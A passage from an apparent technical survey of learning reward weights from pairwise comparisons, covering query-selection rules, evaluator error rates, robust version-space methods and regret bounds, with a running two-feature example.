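The expected information from a comparison is largest when m is one half, where it equals exactly one bit. A comparison that splits the candidates 90 to 10 removes 90 per cent of them one time in ten and only 10 per cent the other nine, so it yields 0.47 bits on average. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) point out in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* that the one-bit ceiling applies to every rule that picks comparisons without knowing w*. For a menu of n options, the ceiling is log₂ n bits.

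A counting argument gives the minimum number of comparisons. After K comparisons, the learner has seen one of at most 2^K sequences of answers, so it has at most 2^K possible final estimates. If it promises to end up within an angle θ of the true weights, then cones of half-angle θ around these estimates must cover every direction it started with. For nonnegative weights, one such cone covers at most a share (2 sin θ)^(d−1) of the starting directions. Therefore

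K ≥ (d − 1) · log₂(1/(2 sin θ)).

A simple procedure comes close to this minimum if the learner can offer any combination of features:

1. Find the feature with the largest weight. Asking whether the evaluator would rather have one unit of feature i or one unit of feature j reveals which weight is larger, so d − 1 comparisons are enough.
2. For each other feature, find the ratio of its weight to the largest one. Ask whether one unit of the feature is worth more than half a unit of the top feature, then try a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Each answer halves the interval that contains the ratio.

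After k halvings per feature, the midpoints are within 1/2^(k+1) of the true ratios, so the estimated direction satisfies sin θ ≤ √(d − 1)/2^(k+1). To guarantee sin θ ≤ ε, the learner needs about

(d − 1) · log₂(√(d − 1)/ε)

comparisons, which is of order d log(1/ε) when ε is small. With ten features, 81 comparisons bring sin θ below 0.006, and no procedure can guarantee this with fewer than 58. The learned weights then lose at most 0.006 on any menu whose options are at most a distance of 1 apart, including menus that nobody has asked about. Nine more comparisons halve that figure. On randomly drawn menus, by contrast, the mismatch rate falls only in proportion to d/T, because the learner can already predict the answer to more and more of them.

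These counts assume that the learner can build every comparison it needs and that the evaluator answers each one correctly. The running example shows why the second assumption becomes harder to satisfy as learning proceeds.

### The next question in the running example

After two choices, the candidates lie between 26.6 and 45 degrees. The best third question offers two answers that score equally at the midpoint, 35.8 degrees, such as (0.80, 0.10) and (0.22, 0.91). The evaluator prefers the terse answer by 0.72 to 0.70, which rules out every angle below 35.8. The learner can continue in the same way, always with two answers a distance of 1 apart.

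| Question | Answers tie at | Lead of the better answer | Angles that remain | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.8° | 0.019 | 35.8° to 45° | 4.6° |
| 4 | 40.4° | 0.061 | 35.8° to 40.4° | 2.3° |
| 5 | 38.1° | 0.021 | 35.8° to 38.1° | 1.2° |
| 6 | 36.93° | 0.001 | 35.8° to 36.93° | 0.6° |

Four questions reduce the uncertainty angle from 9.2 degrees to 0.6. But as the range narrows around the true weights, the options in each question become nearly tied. In question 6, the evaluator has to notice a lead of 0.001.

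### Cutting across the longest axis

With more than two features, infinitely many boundaries halve the version space, and some are much more useful than others. For example, cutting a needle-shaped space along its length hardly reduces the uncertainty angle. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) proposed cutting across the longest axis instead. Conjoint analysis is a type of market research that infers how much people value each product feature from their choices between products.

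Their learner puts upper limits on the weights, which makes the version space a polyhedron, and designs each comparison in three steps:

1. Find the analytic centre, the point with the largest geometric mean of distances to the polyhedron's sides. Then compute an ellipsoid around it that approximates the polyhedron's shape. (Finding the longest line inside the polyhedron itself is intractable with many features.)
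2. Follow the ellipsoid's longest axis in both directions until it meets the polyhedron's boundary. The two end points are the weights of two imaginary customers with very different tastes.
3. Give both customers the same budget, and price each feature at its weight in the analytic centre. The comparison consists of the product that each customer would buy.

Both customers spend nearly their whole budget, so the two products are worth about the same under the central weights, and the boundary passes close to the centre. The boundary also separates the two customers, because each prefers their own product. Their values match only approximately because real product features come in fixed steps. For a menu of four products, the learner uses the two longest axes.

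Toubia and colleagues tested the rule on simulated respondents, 1,000 in each condition, who each answered 16 questions with four products per question. The benefit depended on how the researchers then estimated the weights. When respondents answered fairly accurately and had similar tastes, a statistical model that pools everyone's answers predicted 76 per cent of new choices after polyhedral questions and 75 per cent after random ones. Estimates from each respondent's answers alone, the relevant method for a learner with a single evaluator, predicted 70 per cent after polyhedral questions and 63 per cent after random ones. When respondents made many errors and had similar tastes, a fixed questionnaire led to slightly better predictions than the polyhedral one under both methods.

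They also used the method with 354 potential students of a business school's executive programmes. Each person answered 12 questions by choosing one of four programmes, described by eight features such as format, classmates' ages and tuition. Of those who began this part of the survey, 95 per cent finished it. The estimated weights fitted all 12 choices. Estimates from the early questions predicted later answers correctly almost exactly one time in four, which is the chance rate that well-balanced questions should produce.

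But these results aren't evidence that people answered accurately. Every question splits the polyhedron, so some candidates survive whichever answer the respondent gives. A respondent who clicked at random would also have produced a perfect fit and chance-level predictions. Contradictions are easier to detect when respondents also state how strongly they prefer one product. Toubia and colleagues note that in this format the polyhedron becomes empty after enough questions. The business school needed a single questionnaire, so the study doesn't compare the polyhedral rule with any other.

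Later versions soften the cuts. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* adds response errors to the model, because under hard cuts an early error affects all later questions. Sauré and Vielma's *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* replaces the polyhedron with an ellipsoid of plausible weights. According to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), this approach uses Bayesian updating but keeps some of the polyhedral method's interpretability. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) builds on the original rule, and *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) extends it to choices between lotteries to learn how people value gains and distort probabilities.

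### Asking only what a decision needs

A learner that has to recommend one option from a known set X can often stop long before it knows the weights. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, measure how much an option x could lose by its maximum regret over the version space V:

MR(x) = max over w in V and x′ in X of w·(x′ − x).

The learner recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret. The x′ that attains this maximum is the option's witness, the alternative that could be better by the largest margin. Commonly, the learner then asks the evaluator to compare the recommendation with its witness. If the maximum regret is zero, the recommendation is best under every surviving candidate and the learner can stop.

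In the running example, after two choices the learner must choose between the terse answer (0.3, 0.9) and the long one (0.8, 0.1). Choosing the terse answer could lose at most 0.09, if the true weights were at 26.6 degrees, while choosing the long one could lose 0.21, if they were at 45. The learner therefore recommends the terse answer and asks the evaluator to compare it with the long one. The evaluator prefers the terse answer, which brings the maximum regret to zero even though every angle from 32 to 45 degrees remains possible. The halving question at 35.8 degrees would also have settled the decision, but only because the evaluator would have favoured brevity. The opposite reply would have left the tipping angle of 32 degrees inside the range.

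Boutilier and colleagues contrast this rule with Toubia's, which reduces uncertainty everywhere, even where that uncertainty doesn't affect any available product. They also let the learner ask what a person means by a vague feature such as a car's "safety". *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring* (Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith, 2021) applies minimax regret to fleets of robots. Each option is a full set of tours, and the weights determine the value of visiting each region.

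The rule needs few questions because it doesn't try to recover the weights. It therefore works well for recommendations but less well for reward models, since the regret guarantee covers only the options in X. If a system later produces something outside X, the surviving candidates may score it differently. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, add that minimax-regret methods are fast but don't tolerate inconsistent answers.

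### Why volume removal can favour identical options

For an error-free evaluator, the distance between the two options does not matter, because only the direction of the difference between them determines the cut. But a person finds it much harder to choose between two nearly identical options. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. The question that splits this range in half could be whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

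They show that this is a flaw in a popular rule for robot rewards called volume removal, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017. Under this rule, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights and models the evaluator's choices as noisy. Let p_w be the probability that an evaluator with weights w picks the first option, and let p̄ be its average over the learner's current beliefs. For a comparison of two options, volume removal maximises

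1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)²,

which reaches its highest value, one half, whenever p̄ is one half. This can happen in two very different ways. In a good question, half of the candidates would almost certainly pick the first option and the other half the second. But p̄ is also one half when the two options are identical and every evaluator would toss a coin. The answer then reveals nothing, yet the question gets the best possible score. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question often gets stuck on one that isn't optimal by the rule's own measure.

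They propose maximising information gain instead:

H(p̄) − the average of H(p_w).

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the evaluator's own uncertainty when answering. Identical options score 1 − 1 = 0. A question scores 1 − 0 = 1 if the candidates split evenly between the two answers and each predicts its answer with certainty. If the evaluator never errs, the second term is always zero and both rules select an even split.

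Suppose the evaluator in the running example follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time when it leads by 0.1. Consider two questions that both tie at 35.8 degrees, one with answers a distance of 1 apart and the other with answers 0.1 apart. Volume removal gives them the same score, but the first yields about 0.13 bits and the second 0.0015 bits, roughly 80 times less.

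A simpler remedy is to prefer options that are far apart. *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces* (2017) describes a learner that looks for options with nearly equal estimated rewards but very different features. It also favours options with high estimated rewards, so that the user sees good suggestions while answering.

These rules all choose one question at a time, because finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general. Bıyık and colleagues argued in 2019 that, for information gain, this is nearly as good as the best sequence because later questions have diminishing returns. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), no longer claims this guarantee. The argument requires returns to diminish even when each question depends on earlier answers, and information gain doesn't have this property. Volume removal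 does have a guarantee, but it counts volume before the learner rescales its beliefs, so a comparison between identical options appears to make progress.

### Tests with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with human participants. Fifteen people judged simulated driving and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people judged a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart when answering those questions.

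At the end of the simulated tasks, participants saw one behaviour optimised for each set of learned weights, and on average preferred the one from information gain. This is direct evidence of how useful the learned reward is, but it comes from 15 people and tasks with only four features. Participants had also ranked the features beforehand to encourage consistent answers. In simulations with 100 random evaluators per task, information gain learned faster than volume removal in all four environments, but it was only slightly better than random questions at avoiding wrong answers.

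The follow-up tested whether comparisons produce a better reward than demonstrations. Fifteen people trained a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. The researchers then optimised the arm's behaviour for each learned reward and showed participants the results in new layouts. Participants preferred the arm trained with comparisons. With the reward learned from demonstrations alone, the arm didn't try to reach the goal in many cases. In several of these cases, the learned weight on avoiding the obstacle was too high, which became a problem when the obstacle was closer than in training.

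The result shows that an error in the weights that causes little trouble in one setting can ruin behaviour in another. It is weaker evidence for comparisons in general, because many participants struggled to steer the arm by keyboard and gave poor demonstrations. Participants didn't find the comparisons significantly easier, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question.

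### When the evaluator chooses the comparisons

The one-bit limit doesn't apply if someone who knows the weights picks the comparisons. In the running example, a teacher could narrow the weights to a small range with two comparisons, using one pair of answers that ties just below 36.9 degrees and another that ties just above. A learner that doesn't know the weights needs one more question each time it halves the remaining range.

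Mirenzi and Admoni measured this advantage in simulations with 10 to 30 features. They counted the rounds until the average cosine between the learner's candidate weights and the true weights reached 0.8. A learner that chose its own comparisons needed about 1.6 rounds per feature, and one with an ideal teacher needed about 0.8 rounds per feature.

Unlike the ideal teacher, a real one may not know what the learner already believes, for example when several family members take turns teaching a household robot. With four alternating teachers who saw only their own lessons, the number of rounds per feature rose to 1.1, because teachers repeated what the robot had learned from others. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore let the learner show the teacher a pair of options that the learner can already rank. The learner estimates what the teacher thinks it knows and picks the pair that corrects the largest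 part of the teacher's error. This lowered the number of rounds per feature to about 0.95. A statement summarising the learner's average belief didn't help with 20 or more features.

They then tested these statements with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. In each condition, participants taught eight rounds, and a simulated co-teacher taught another eight that participants couldn't see. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the true weights with targeted statements than with no statements or with summaries. The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences. Participants removed more regret in their own rounds with targeted statements than with no statements, but not more than with summaries.

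The experiment also included conditions in which the robot chose the comparisons, but the paper doesn't analyse them. The evidence that teaching is faster than answering questions therefore comes from the simulations. Participants also saw a picture of the correct arrangement. An evaluator who understands the objective only implicitly, which is the usual reason for inferring a reward, may not be able to teach this way.

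### Which comparisons the learner can build

The learner can halve the version space only by comparing two options whose features differ in exactly the right proportions, and such options may not exist. Before asking about two available options, Wilde and colleagues' learner checks whether earlier answers already settle which one ranks higher, because if they do, the question would reveal nothing.

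A fixed catalogue has a finite number of useful comparisons. The running example's first two menus contain four answers, which form six pairs. After the first two choices, the only tipping angle left inside the range is 36.9 degrees, where the evaluator is indifferent. Whichever answer the evaluator picks in that comparison, the range stays at least eight degrees wide, and no further question about these four answers can narrow it. The remaining candidates agree on every choice from the catalogue, so the remaining width doesn't affect which of the four answers to recommend, though it can affect the scores of new ones.

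Shi and Knox avoid the problem by inventing the options. A developer first chooses measurable outcomes for a task, such as a trip's duration and cost. The learner then computes the centre of the version space, picks a boundary through it, and constructs two hypothetical trajectories whose difference in outcomes is perpendicular to that boundary. The evaluator says which trajectory they would rather have. The learner can scale up the difference until it is meaningful to the evaluator, round the numbers, or move both options closer to familiar situations.

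Standard results on cutting-plane methods show that this takes on the order of n log(nR/ε) questions for n outcomes, where R is the size of the initial box of weights and ε is the tolerance. Shi and Knox suggest the analytic centre for most problems. When answers are hard to obtain, they recommend the volumetric centre, which removes more volume per question. Both bounds are based on volume, so they don't by themselves rule out a long, thin region. To avoid one, the learner would also have to choose boundaries that cross the long axis, as Toubia and colleagues do.

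The paper reports no experiment with people. Its guarantee assumes that the evaluator can judge any combination of outcomes, including ones no real trajectory could produce, and would judge a description of behaviour the same way as the behaviour itself.

Shi and Knox list as an advantage that their set of constraints never contains a conflict. As in the executive-education study, this is because the learner asks only questions for which either answer would be consistent with the earlier answers. An evaluator's mistakes therefore go undetected. If the evaluator in the running example misjudged question 4 and answered every later question correctly, the learner would settle at 40.4 degrees instead of 36.9, and its constraints would still be consistent.

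## When the evaluator sometimes errs

A strict version space treats every choice as proof about the evaluator's reward weights. But people and AI judges contradict each other and themselves, so a learner that observes them must be able to recover from a wrong answer.

### What one wrong answer does

In the running example, mistakenly choosing (0.5, 0.2) on the second menu lowers the evaluator's reward by only 0.08. But it leaves the learner with the angles from 0 to 26.6 degrees and permanently excludes the true direction, 36.9 degrees.

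The learner's guarantee is now false too. Its uncertainty angle of 13.3 degrees should limit the loss to 0.23 on any menu whose options are at most 1 apart. But its guess is 23.6 degrees from the true weights, so it can lose up to 0.40 on such a menu.

Later the evaluator correctly picks (0.2, 0.6) over (0.5, 0.1), by 0.52 to 0.46. This choice implies that brevity has at least 0.6 times the weight of accuracy, which rules out every angle below 31.0 degrees.

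| Chosen | Rejected | Correct? | What the choice implies | Angles that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6) | yes | w₂ ≤ w₁ | 0° to 45° |
| (0.5, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.6) | no | w₂ ≤ 0.5 w₁ | 0° to 26.6° |
| (0.2, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.1) | yes | w₂ ≥ 0.6 w₁ | none |

The learner can now detect that something is wrong, but it can't identify which choice is the error, because dropping either the second or the third would make the record consistent again.

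Even a careful evaluator will eventually cause this problem. If each answer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that 50 answers are all correct is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. By the 14th comparison, the learner is more likely than not to have seen at least one mistake.

### How often people agree

For a learner with a single evaluator, the most relevant figure is how often people agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers, one written with access to their personal information and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when they had originally called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

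If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, two answers to the same question agree with probability

(1 − ε)² + ε².

An agreement rate of 68 per cent then corresponds to an error rate of 20 per cent. At that error rate, the chance of 50 correct comparisons in a row is about 1 in 70,000. This is a rough estimate from ten people, who could also have changed their minds or switched their answer to "about the same".

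Agreement between people varies with the task. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) cites 80 per cent agreement for MT-Bench, an older set of human judgements of chatbot answers. Three computer scientists who judged replies to peer reviews for *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026) had an agreement rate of 70 per cent. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56 per cent of the time, barely above chance.

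Some published agreement figures are much higher because the researchers filtered the data. These figures are often values of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality controls that included keeping only the three most similar ratings of each answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.89 for preferences in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They also kept the three most similar judgements, and dropped the comparison if even those were far apart. Filtering makes the data easier to fit, but the resulting kappa doesn't show how often an unfiltered evaluator errs.

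Two evaluators with different weights can both choose rationally and still disagree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair of answers. The experts disagreed on half the pairs, counting those where only one of them called a tie. On pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9 per cent of the time. A learner that pools such choices will get contradictory data even if nobody made a mistake.

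AI judges are no more consistent. Jha had three language models judge pairs of answers in both orders, and swapping the order reversed their preference on 24 to 45 per cent of the pairs.

### Keeping candidates that fail a few tests

A learner can avoid discarding the true weights by allowing a few contradictions. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, the learner collects comparisons in batches of N, and each candidate reward gets one vote for every comparison it ranks the same way as the evaluator. The learner assumes that at most a share γ of each batch is wrong, so it keeps every candidate with at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down, instead of requiring all N. If the assumption holds, the true reward is never discarded, because it loses votes only on the wrong answers.

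Suppose the learner in the running example treats the three choices above as one batch and allows for one error.

| Angles | Choices they fit | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 26.6° | first and second | yes |
| 26.6° to 31.0° | first only | no |
| 31.0° to 45° | first and third | yes |
| 45° to 90° | third only | no |

The true weights remain in the set, but so does the range of weights that the mistaken choice favoured. The uncertainty angle is 22.5 degrees, no better than after the first choice alone. The remaining set has also split in two, so it is no longer convex and the centroid and ellipsoid methods no longer apply.

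Batch cutting avoids this difficulty by working with a sample of candidates. The rewards in the experiments were neural networks, and the learner searched from different starting points for 16 that passed the votes. It queried only pairs of behaviours on which more than a quarter of the sample disagreed with the rest. The robot then acted on the average of the 16 rewards.

The researchers tested the method on six simulated robot tasks. A program acted as the evaluator, comparing behaviours by the true reward but giving the wrong answer in a fixed share of comparisons. The baseline was an existing method that fits a single noisy-choice model. The table gives the average true reward over five runs for three of the tasks.

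| Task | Robot that knows the true reward | Baseline, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | Baseline, 30% errors | Batch cutting, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
| Walking | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Standing up (humanoid) | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

This is more direct evidence about reward models than a regret bound, because the robots optimised the learned reward and the researchers scored them by the true one. But the simulated errors were random, and the researchers set γ to the true error rate. In the walking task, they also tried other values of γ when 20 per cent of the choices were errors. Allowing for no errors made the results much worse, while allowing for 30 per cent made little difference.

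A real evaluator's mistakes aren't spread evenly across batches. If the evaluator errs independently 20 per cent of the time, a batch of ten contains more than two errors about a third of the time, and setting γ to 0.2 then eliminates the true reward. Setting γ to 0.5 lowers this risk to 0.6 per cent per batch, but a candidate that ranks options at random would pass 62 per cent of the time. With batches of 100 and γ = 0.3, both risks are below 1 per cent, though the learner needs 100 answers before it can eliminate any candidates.

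### Two ways to measure regret

When the evaluator errs, the option it picks is not the best one, so regret can mean two things. Suppose the evaluator wrongly picks (0.5, 0.2) on the second menu.

| The learner recommends | Loss against the evaluator's choice | Loss against the best option |
|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6), the better answer | −0.08 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.2), the worse answer | 0 | 0.08 |

Against the evaluator's choice, a learner that repeats the mistake has no regret, and one that avoids it has negative regret. Over T rounds, the two measures differ by exactly the evaluator's cumulative suboptimality Δ_T, the total reward it gives up by not choosing the best options:

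regret against the best options = regret against the evaluator's choices + Δ_T.

Sakaue and colleagues measure regret against the evaluator's actual choices because no learner can guarantee low regret against the best options. If the evaluator always chose the same uninformative option, the choices would reveal nothing about the weights, and the loss against the best options could grow in proportion to T. Low regret against the actual choices means that the recommendations are nearly as good as what the evaluator chose, so whether they are good enough depends on how well the evaluator chooses.

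The regret bounds below all use this standard.

### Errors that show up as cycles

For some menus, a learner can detect errors with little computation and start again. Oki and Sakaue study menus with an exchange structure, in which any two options can be brought closer together by swapping single units between them. One such menu is the set of baskets a shopper can fill with exactly three of the items in stock. Each item is a feature, and its weight is its value to the shopper.

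If the shopper takes item i and leaves item j, they could have swapped the two, so w_i ≥ w_j. The learner records this as an arrow from i to j. On these menus, an option is best exactly when no single swap improves it, so the arrows record everything the learner can infer from the choices. The learner can therefore discover only the order of the weights. For example, shoppers with weights (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8, 0.7) always choose identically.

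The learner guesses the centroid of all weight vectors between 0 and 1 that fit the arrows. Every wrong prediction adds an arrow that the guess contradicts, which removes at least 1/e of the remaining volume. Each complete ordering of d items takes up 1/d! of the starting volume, so the volume can't fall below that as long as some ordering fits. The learner therefore makes at most on the order of d log d wrong predictions, or about 33 for ten items.

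Suppose item 2 is worth more than item 3, but the shopper mistakenly picks item 3 over item 2. The learner records the arrow 3 → 2. If the shopper next picks item 1 over item 2, the arrows are still consistent. But when the shopper later picks item 2 over item 3, the arrow 2 → 3 completes a cycle. No set of distinct weights can satisfy both arrows, so at least one choice must have been an error. The learner deletes all the arrows and starts again.

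With C errors there are at most C restarts, because every cycle requires a new error. That makes at most C + 1 phases, each with at most order d log d wrong predictions, and the regret is at most of order

(C + 1) · d log d.

The learner doesn't need to know C. Errors that haven't yet produced a cycle do limited harm, because the learner must have correctly predicted any new choice that adds no arrow.

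Restarting doesn't work as well with general menus, because a version space can keep shrinking forever without becoming empty, so an error might never be detected. The number of wrong predictions has no similar limit, and if the true weights are no longer in the version space, each wrong prediction may be serious.

### Counting how much the errors cost

Counting errors treats a near-tie the same as a blunder. When Sakaue and colleagues allow for errors, they use Δ_T instead. Misjudging two answers that differ by 0.001 adds 0.001 to Δ_T, while the mistake on the second menu adds 0.08. Their regret bound is of order

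d log T + √(Δ_T · d log T),

which is the same as the bound for an error-free evaluator when Δ_T is zero.

The best step size depends on how much the evaluator errs, so when this is unknown, the learner has to try several. MetaGrad does this by running about log T copies of the online Newton step with different step sizes and averaging their estimates, giving more weight to copies that have done well.

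As before, let a_t = (w* − ŵ_t)·δ_t, where δ_t is the evaluator's choice minus the learner's recommendation. Let Σ be the sum of the a_t, which is at least as large as the regret, and let ℓ_t be the reward that the evaluator gives up in round t. The proof has five steps:

1. The recommendation can't be better than the best option, so w*·δ_t ≥ −ℓ_t. Since ŵ_t·δ_t ≤ 0, it follows that a_t ≥ −ℓ_t. With an error-free evaluator, a_t could never be negative.
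2. If B is the largest size a_t can have, then a_t² ≤ B|a_t| ≤ B(a_t + 2ℓ_t).
3. Summing over all rounds shows that the a_t² add up to at most B(Σ + 2Δ_T).
4. MetaGrad guarantees that Σ is at most a constant times √(V · d log T) + B · d log T, where V is the sum of the a_t².
5. Combining steps 3 and 4 gives an inequality with Σ on the left and √(Σ + 2Δ_T) on the right. Since a square root grows more slowly than the quantity itself, Σ is at most of order d log T + √(Δ_T · d log T), treating B as a constant.

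Sakaue and colleagues also derive a result for a single, fixed weight vector. Suppose that menus and choices come independently from one distribution, and that no choice gives up more than Δ. If the learner averages all its estimates, the evaluator's choices look hardly worse under this average than under the true weights. The expected difference is at most of order

(d log T)/T + √(Δ · (d log T)/T),

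so it shrinks to zero even if the evaluator never stops making errors. This is only a guarantee about fit, which even the zero vector achieves perfectly.

### An evaluator who only has to match the recommendation

The variable-metric method of Cai and colleagues tolerates many errors without modification because, as in the cutting game generally, the evaluator's choice only has to be at least as good as the recommendation. If a map service recommends the fifth-best route and the user takes the third-best, the user has erred, but the regret bound of about 20.8d still holds.

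This doesn't help much with pairwise comparisons, where an evaluator who errs always picks the worse option. If the learner also recommended that option, it makes no update and has no regret against the evaluator's choice. If the learner recommended the better option, the condition fails, and this happens for more of the evaluator's errors as the learner becomes more accurate.

Cai and colleagues therefore also analyse errors that break the condition. In their cutting game, an error can put the true weights on the wrong side of a boundary. Let E be the sum of these distances over all rounds. If the learner knows an upper limit on E and reduces its step sizes accordingly, its total loss in the rounds with valid answers is at most

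14d + 6E,

with E set to that limit, and the regret is at most twice as much. No method can avoid a loss that grows in proportion to E under this way of counting.

The learner needs the upper limit because its steps shrink so quickly that its estimate can move only a limited total distance. An adversary could use false answers to push the estimate away from the true weights until the remaining steps are too small to bring it back. Even if the adversary then answered honestly forever, the learner would lose a similar amount in every round. Halving the usual step sizes gives some protection with little downside, and lets the method handle any E up to about 2.3d. For ten features, this covers at least 13 errors of the worst possible kind.

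### Errors at a constant rate

People don't stop making mistakes after a fixed number, so C, Δ_T and E all tend to grow in proportion to T. If the evaluator errs in 5 per cent of rounds and gives up 0.08 each time, then C = 0.05T and Δ_T = 0.004T.

| Bound | Growth with T at a constant error rate | Average regret per round against the evaluator's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Oki and Sakaue | T | need not shrink |
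| Sakaue and colleagues | √(T log T) | shrinks to zero |
| Cai and colleagues | T | need not shrink |

With ten items and 5 per cent of choices wrong, the restart method's bound allows 0.05 × 33, or about 1.6, wrong predictions per round, so it guarantees nothing. It becomes informative only if fewer than about 3 per cent of choices are wrong. The bound from Cai and colleagues is proportional to the errors, so it is useful only if they are small or rare. Neither method's bound grows with T for an error-free evaluator, but both do when errors continue.

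The square-root bound is the most useful here. If the horizon quadruples, the regret bound only slightly more than doubles. A bound on regret against the best options must also include the evaluator's own losses of 0.004 per round. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the recommendations are, on average, about as good as the evaluator's choices.

No learner can guarantee more than this if the errors can follow any pattern. An evaluator who always misjudges the second menu but gets the first one right makes the same choices on these two menus as an error-free evaluator with weights at 20 degrees. If errors are random, the learner can do better than the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator picks the better of two answers 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion. After seeing the evaluator choose from the same pair 11 times, a learner that recommends the majority choice is right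 about 99 per cent of the time.

### Soft updating

The Bradley–Terry model extends this averaging to different menus. It assumes that an evaluator with weights w picks x over x′ with probability

P(x over x′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k w·(x − x′))),

where k determines how sharply the evaluator distinguishes between rewards. If k is zero, every choice is a coin toss. The Bradley–Terry evaluator considered earlier, with 73 per cent correct choices at a lead of 0.1, has k = 10. For this evaluator, the mistake on the second menu had a probability of 31 per cent.

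The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this model as the basis of the most common objective for training reward models. Developers usually look for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. For linear rewards this is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it. But finding the weights that contradict the fewest choices is NP-hard in general.

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over the weights, starting with a prior. After each observed choice, it multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability of that choice under those weights, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The next table shows how a learner that starts with every angle equally likely updates on the same three choices that emptied the version space.

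| After | 0° to 26.6° | 26.6° to 45° (contains the truth) | 45° to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| no choices | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| the correct first choice | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| the mistaken second choice | 77% | 19% | 3% |
| the correct third choice | 46% | 42% | 12% |

A mistaken choice moves probability away from the true weights, but the next correct choice restores much of it. Contradictory answers are also informative, because if the evaluator gives opposite answers to the same comparison, the posterior shifts towards weights under which the two options are nearly tied.

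A version space is the limiting case of this procedure. As k grows, the probability of an error falls to zero, and the posterior becomes uniform over the weights that fit every choice. With a finite k, the learner never rules anything out, so it lacks the bound that the uncertainty angle puts on the loss over all remaining candidates. It can only estimate how probable a large loss is, and this estimate depends on whether the model of errors is right.

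*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a recent example with linear rewards. A language model proposed about 12 features of an answer, such as the relevance of the personal information it used. The researchers fitted weights to people's choices with logistic regression, which has the same form as Bradley–Terry. The fitted model correctly predicted 73 per cent of strong preferences among people outside its training data, compared with 60 per cent for a language model asked to judge directly. Participants agreed with themselves on strong preferences 74 per cent of the time, so by the simple error formula even a perfect model of their tastes would predict only about 85 per cent of their choices.

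### Do people err as the model assumes?

Under Bradley–Terry, errors are common when two options are nearly tied and very rare when one is clearly better. With k = 10, the probability of a wrong answer is only 0.7 per cent when the better option leads by 0.5. If someone clicks the wrong button on such a pair, the estimate has to move a long way to make that choice more probable. A simple remedy is to assume that every answer has the same chance of being a slip, whatever the options.

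In the robot experiments described above, the simulated evaluator flipped its answers at random, so clear comparisons were as likely to go wrong as close ones. The baseline did poorly with 30 per cent errors partly because these errors did not fit its model. An evaluator who erred mainly on near-ties would probably have harmed its results less.

The evidence from people is mixed. Participants in the memory study changed their minds more often about slight preferences than about strong ones, as the model predicts, but they failed to repeat a quarter of their strong preferences. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers disagreed roughly as often when the two language models behind the answers were far apart in overall quality as when they were close. Jha's result is weaker evidence, because a good model can still write a bad answer.

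Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raise a more basic objection, that some answers don't reflect any preference. They looked for people who had rated identical or very similar content more than once. One person rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a chatbot's standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. These are ratings rather than choices, but someone with no view about greetings would still have to pick one if asked to choose between two. If they picked at random, a Bradley–Terry model would treat their choices as evidence that the two greetings are equally good.

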